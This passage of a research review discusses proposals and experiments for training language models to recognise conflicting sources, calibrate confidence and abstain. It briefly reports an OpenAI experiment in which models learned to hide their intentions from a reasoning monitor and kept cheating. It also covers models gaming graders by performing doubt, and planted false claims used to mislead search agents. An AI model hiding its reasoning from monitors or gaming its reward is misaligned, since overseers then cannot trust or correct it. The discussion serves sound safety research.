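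These are probabilities of actions, so they correspond more closely to a language model's token probabilities than to its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem in a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training that rewarded only correctness, the token probabilities of its answers had an ECE of 0.36, because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then wrote it with near certainty. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

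Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also varied how often the original training games showed the switch to the hammer at the right time. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, reinforcement learning usually taught the models to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of the 90 training runs of standard length learned to switch. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer in those runs, because the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level.

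The reason is how the training compares attempts. All three teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. The chance was 10% with about 10 such groups and 90% with about 80.

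A calibration reward can teach a model to lower its confidence in a wrong answer even if it never finds the right one. Suppose a model attempts a question with conflicting documents three times and gives the same wrong answer each time, with 90%, 90% and 60% confidence. With a reward for right answers only, all three attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With a calibration reward at λ = 1, they score −0.81, −0.81 and −0.36, so training favours the less confident response. But if the model states 90% every time, the scores are equal again, so its stated confidence has to vary before training can correct it.

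Learning to resolve the conflict is harder, because the model has to succeed at least occasionally. Suppose that on questions with conflicting pages, a search agent opens a third page and finds the right answer in 1 of 200 attempts. A group of eight attempts then has about a 4% chance of containing a success, so the agent would need about 890 such questions to produce 35 groups with at least one success. If 5% of the training questions had conflicting pages, it would need nearly 18,000 training questions overall.

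The threshold of 35 comes from one artificial world, so it shows only how quickly the requirement grows when conflicts are rare. The largest model in the puzzle experiments had 85 million parameters, and the evidence came from the model's own failed actions, not from documents. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked at OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, but could not train it because it did not play whole games reliably enough. A larger model may already check a third page often enough to learn from its successes. If not, a separate reward for naming the conflict could reinforce that earlier step before the agent has found the right answer.

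## Rewarding a model for recognising disagreement

A reward for right answers gives a model no credit for noticing a conflict that it fails to resolve. *The Confidence Collision* (Phan, 2026) proposes an extra phase after a model's usual training that rewards it for noticing conflicts. The proposal is untested, and Phan, its only author, has built no prototype. Phan used Claude Opus 4.6 to help with the ideas and the drafting, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro to criticise the drafts.

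### The case for another training phase

Phan argues that a model that hasn't been trained to use disagreement will settle on the first search result, overlook conflicts, and answer as confidently as before. Search then only gives it "more information to be poorly calibrated about".

The three main experiments behind this argument support it unevenly. In the Synthetic Web, GPT-5 stayed confident after reading a false top result, which fits the claim, although the experiment did not isolate rank as the cause. Pandey's small models often failed to extract an answer from a passage that contained it, a reading problem that would occur without any conflict. Xuan and colleagues found that search raised confidence in mistakes, but they reduced the problem with a reward that was not based on conflict. GPT-5.4 also resolved most *DRNoise* conflicts once its prompt held all the records, so "will misuse"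 is too strong a claim to make about every model.

The new phase would follow alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. Developers already add late phases that teach models to refuse harmful requests. Phan concedes that this is a weak precedent, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice, whereas confidence has to rise and fall with the evidence. A model that learns to doubt its sources might also doubt its safety instructions, and the proposal does not resolve this risk.

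### Checking a few outputs in a hundred

During the new phase, trainers would compare a random share of the model's outputs with trusted references, such as curated collections, factual databases or invented worlds whose facts the designers know. The share would be small (Phan gives 1 to 5% as an illustration) because looking things up is far slower than having another model grade the answer. It would vary unpredictably and could be higher for disputed subjects.

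The idea comes from auditing. The US tax authority audited 0.2% of individual returns in fiscal year 2023, and 2.9% of those from the highest earners. A study that Phan cites found that an audit changed taxpayers' behaviour for at least 14 years. But taxpayers change because they expect another audit, while a model in training has no such expectation and, as Phan acknowledges, responds only to the rewards it accumulates.

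The size of the penalty therefore matters. Suppose the ordinary grader gives a bonus of 0.1 for sounding confident, and trainers check 2% of outputs. Even if every confident answer were unjustified, the penalty for failing a check would have to exceed 5 to outweigh the bonus on average.

Phan insists that checks use the references directly, because a model can learn to fool a trained grader. But Phan later suggests training a grader on the checked outputs to score the unchecked ones, which would reintroduce that risk.

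### Grading by the state of the evidence

The reward would depend on what the trusted references show.

| Trusted references | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Clear consensus | The right answer, with calibrated confidence |
| Real disagreement | Noticing the disagreement and expressing matching uncertainty |
| No clear resolution | Abstaining or pointing out the ambiguity |

In the second case, the model would get no credit for choosing a side. Conflicts between its memory and a document would count, as would conflicts between documents.

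Phan wants confidence to be proportional to how far trusted sources agree, but warns that counting them is too crude. In the two-answer calculation, suppose the model's memory favours neither answer and each source is independent and right 80% of the time. If two sources support A and one supports B, confidence in A should be 80%. If six support A and three support B, the share supporting A is still two thirds, but confidence in A should be over 98%. Training the model to match the share of agreeing sources would therefore make it underconfident.

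The model would practise in misleading search environments, with false articles near the top of the results, claims on which reasonable sources disagree, and manipulative wording. Phan suggests the Synthetic Web as a template. The grader would use the trusted references, kept separate from the pages the model reads.

### What a false flag should cost

Phan gives no figures for the reward. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose a correct conflict flag earns 1, a false flag costs c, and silence earns 0. If the model thinks the chance of a conflict is p, flagging earns on average

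p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when p exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). The model should therefore flag when p is above 0.5 if c is 1, and above 0.75 if c is 3. If false flags carry no penalty, flagging everything gets as much reward as perfect detection, and more than any detector that misses a conflict.

A small penalty for false flags, c, may not be enough early in training, when the model can't yet tell which questions contain conflicts. If half the training questions do, flagging every question scores higher than never flagging as long as c is below 1. Trainers could also penalise missed conflicts. If that penalty is m, the threshold for flagging becomes c ÷ (1 + c + m), or 0.6 when c is 3 and m is 1.

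How far a user can rely on a flag also depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose a model flags 80% of conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of the other questions. If 25% of questions have conflicts, 73% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% have conflicts, 14% of its flags are correct. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) uses similar quantities to derive a limit on the extra errors of a conflict-detecting system. The limit includes missed conflicts and the errors that follow correct and false flags.

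An answer can correctly report a conflict between sources and still be inadequate. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of workplace questions, scores an answer 1 if it reports a conflict and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, a memo gives the date of an event as 28 October, while a website notice says it has moved to 29 October. An answer that reports both dates as a conflict gets full marks. But the notice appears to settle the question, and a model rewarded only for reporting conflicts would get no extra credit for working that out.

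A conflict also does not show which side is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found in its tests that the gap between a model's own answer and the one its context supported was larger when the context was wrong, but was the same whether or not the model was right.

### A reward for using evidence well

The experiment closest to the proposal is in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, by Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026). They began with 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same origin, and a further 12.5% overlooked a conflict. A reward for correctness alone would have scored both groups the same as well-supported answers.

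Zhao and colleagues grade an answer in steps and stop at the first failure, which gives a label from 1 to 7. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs) to apply this scale. It correctly labelled 83.9% of the examples in their benchmark.

Next, they used it to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on 2,624 questions with fixed search results. The reward rose in equal steps from 0 for label 1 to 1 for label 7, and did not depend on whether the answer was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to compute the reward during this training, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after.

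| Label | Where the answer stopped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources with one origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Overlooked a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Combined the evidence badly, or did not say who disagreed | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Described the conflict but weighed it badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every step | 25 | 50 |

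The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model learned more than how to format citations. The counts partly support this. The average rose from 3.88 to 4.32 among answers with a relevant citation, but roughly two thirds of the total gain came from fewer answers lacking a relevant citation.

The improvement in noticing conflict was small. Before training, 161 answers reached the conflict step and 63 of them (39%) overlooked a conflict. After training, 316 reached it and 110 (35%) overlooked one. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different questions, some of which had no conflict to notice.

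On this scale, overlooking a conflict lowers the reward for an otherwise perfect answer from 1 to 0.5. The scale has no separate label for inventing a conflict, but if the grader treats it as badly combined evidence, the reward falls to 0.67. Flagging a conflict would then give a higher expected reward than not flagging whenever the chance of a conflict was above 40%.

This is the best evidence so far that a reward can improve how a model presents and weighs its sources. It does not test Phan's main claim, because Zhao and colleagues did not measure stated confidence and report no gain in task performance. The evaluation also applied the same steps as the reward, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy them. The data were mainly Chinese and came from one service.

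### Rewards for finding the answer or abstaining

Yang, Zeng and Li trained search agents not to be misled by copies of a false claim. For each question, they knew which Wikipedia passage stated the answer. They altered the collection the agents searched by duplicating that passage, adding copies of a false or true claim, rewriting the passage to change the answer, or deleting the evidence. True and false claims had the same wording apart from the answer, so the agents could not use style or the number of copies to tell which was true.

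The agents first needed examples of success. Most of the puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had failed to learn because they lacked them. To produce these examples, the researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model hints about which articles to find. They kept its successful searches, removed the hints, and fine-tuned the agents on them.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, a right answer scored 1 if the agent had found the true passage and 0.25 if it hadn't. Abstaining scored 1 when the evidence was missing and 0 when it was available, and a wrong answer scored −λ. Once the agent has found the true passage, it should answer if its chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which has the same form as the flagging threshold. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so at that point the agent should answer even if it is only 10% sure.

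Standard GRPO would cancel out the size of the penalty, because it divides each attempt's score by the spread of scores in its group. If two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong, each abstention gets an adjusted score of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever the penalty λ is. Training with this division made agents abstain on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, so Yang, Zeng and Li dropped it. The division would also undermine Phan's rare checks. If one of eight otherwise equal attempts fails a check, its adjusted score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 5 or 500.

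The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures are for collections with eight copies of a false claim.

| Training | Right answers replaced by the false claim | Found the true passage | Accuracy | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Sample searches only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
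| New reward only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Both, with no penalty for wrong answers | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
| Both, with the penalty | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The new reward helped only after the agent had seen successful searches. The penalty barely changed how often copies misled the agent, but it made it abstain more often when the evidence was missing. But the agent also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, so its abstentions were a weak sign of missing evidence. Accuracy also remained low.

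An agent can earn this reward without telling the user that sources disagree. The same is true of two related methods. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to rely on memory and when to rely on documents. Its test cases include contradictory passages. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) explains that the model must decide between the claims in such passages.

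*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Yang, Zeng and Li tested an agent trained this way, using the agent's own prompt, and it never abstained after they deleted the evidence. When given eight copies of a false claim, it replaced 58.6% of its right answers with the false one. Training an agent to abstain in one setting evidently does not guarantee that it will abstain in another.

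### Doubt as a performance

A model might learn to sound doubtful without learning to assess evidence. Phan calls this the verification proxy trap and regards it as the main unsolved risk. The model could hedge on familiar controversies, or hedge only in situations that resemble training.

Zhao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while building their grader. In early data, about 81% of the examples that weighed a conflict badly used emphatic or absolute wording. A grader trained on these examples could have learned to penalise a confident tone, and a model trained on its scores would then have learned to sound cautious, so the researchers rewrote the examples in a neutral tone.

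Phan also cites an OpenAI experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. Light training improved behaviour, but with heavier training, models learned to hide their intentions from the monitor and continued to cheat.

Four experiments are proposed in reply. Three of them compare ways of training a model: with or without outside checks, with a reward for detecting conflict or an ordinary reward, and on misleading or curated search results. The fourth, the reverse collision test, is meant to separate real calibration from performed doubt.

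Phan's example is an invented drug, ZR-7. During training, the model sees some studies reporting that the liver processes the drug and others reporting that the kidneys excrete it. A later study resolves the conflict by showing that the liver breaks the drug down and the kidneys then excrete the products. A well-calibrated model should now give that answer confidently. If it still says the question is disputed, it has learned to associate the topic with doubt. If it cites the new study but keeps hedging, the result is ambiguous.

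The test also needs topics that were never disputed and topics that are still disputed, because a model that had become more confident about everything would pass a test that used only ZR-7. Invented subjects are useful because a model may be unsure about a real subject when its training data is old. Phan would consider the proposal refuted if, across reasonable variations, calibration did not improve, the model's doubt depended on the topic instead of the evidence, or the gains disappeared outside training.

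A model could pass the ZR-7 test by always favouring the newest study, so the test needs a control for this. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, then reporting how often the model changes its answer when it shouldn't. Adding a badly run study of ZR-7 would apply that idea here.

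### Planted disputes and trusted references

If models learn to express doubt whenever sources disagree, anyone can create doubt by publishing false claims. Phan gives vaccines, climate change and a company's reported earnings as possible targets. The proposed defence is to reward a model only for noticing conflict among trusted sources with a known origin, and to discount other sources.

Recognising disagreement is easier in training, where the designers control the references. A deployed model has to judge sources itself, and false labels can mislead it. It would also have to count copies of the same source only once, or a single planted story could look like widespread dissent.

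Documents added to create artificial conflicts can be recognisable by features unrelated to their claims. Zhao and colleagues added such documents to search results, and a simple rule based on date format, page clutter and length identified 90.5% of them with no false alarms. After they matched the added documents to the surrounding pages, the rule identified none. A model trained on the first version could have learned to spot added documents by their layout, which would be little help against a careful attacker.

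Someone must also choose the trusted references and decide which questions are still open. Phan acknowledges that this centralises authority and offers no neutral solution. One option is a collection that libraries, universities and cultural organisations maintain jointly. Phan argues that current training already depends on someone's judgement of what makes a good answer, and that people could at least challenge explicit references.

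That is a fair defence only if outsiders can inspect the references. Inspection matters because, in a theoretical result that Phan cites, a model that repeatedly retrains on outputs a checker has approved moves toward the checker's beliefs, including its errors. The proof covers a simple statistical model, and small experiments support the result. Using several independent references helps if their errors differ, but not if they share a bias.

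### Whether scoring correctness is enough

A proper scoring rule applied to correctness already rewards a model for lowering its confidence when disagreement predicts mistakes. Phan accepts that such training works, citing *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). *Rewarding Doubt* reports that training on trivia reduced calibration error on medical questions from 0.448 to 0.115. The objection is that this training needs a right answer to score against, and contested questions may not have one.

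But every question in the Synthetic Web, the proposal's main evidence and suggested training ground, has a right answer. In the question about the maximum penalty, the trusted references would agree on $2.5 million, so under Phan's own rules the model should give that answer with calibrated confidence. A model that only reported a dispute would fail. For such questions, a proper score might be enough if the training set contained plenty of realistic conflicts.

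The case for rewarding a model for recognising disagreement is stronger when no answer is agreed, or when the reward needs to separate a right answer based on good evidence from one that ignored a conflict. A related experiment on spotting errors suggests that rewarding detection directly can also help. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness left a model worse at finding incorrect statements than it was after supervised training. Only the version with an added reward for identifying incorrect statements consistently beat the supervised model, though it also received other rewards.

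The two rewards should remain separate, because a model can be right to report a conflict and still be confident. In the earlier example, the model's memory gave A a probability of 60%. One source of reliability 0.95 supported A and two of reliability 0.7 supported B, which justified raising confidence in A to 84%. Phan allows for such cases when the trusted references clearly favour one side. A direct test would train two models on the same conflicting documents, one with a proper score and the other with the same score plus a reward for flagging conflicts, then compare their calibration on new conflicts. No such comparison appears to have been published.

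### Paying for training more than once

Phan argues that a wrapper costs something on every query, while training is a one-time cost. If training cost $200,000 and saved one cent per query, for example, it would pay for itself after 20 million queries. An operator who had to retrain every six months would need 20 million queries in each six-month period to break even.

A model that learns to notice when two pages disagree should keep that ability when the facts change. But the references used for grading go out of date as disputes get settled, reliable sites decline, and attackers change their methods. Phan acknowledges that maintaining the references takes continuing work. A company that replaces its model would also have to repeat the training phase.

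Zhao and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model using four machines with eight accelerators each, a fifth machine for the grader, and roughly 300,000 grading calls. These figures exclude the resources needed to build the grader, and the requirements for a frontier model are unknown.

A trained model can still need extra computation for each query, although Phan says it would not. The agents that Yang, Zeng and Li trained resisted copied claims partly by searching more.
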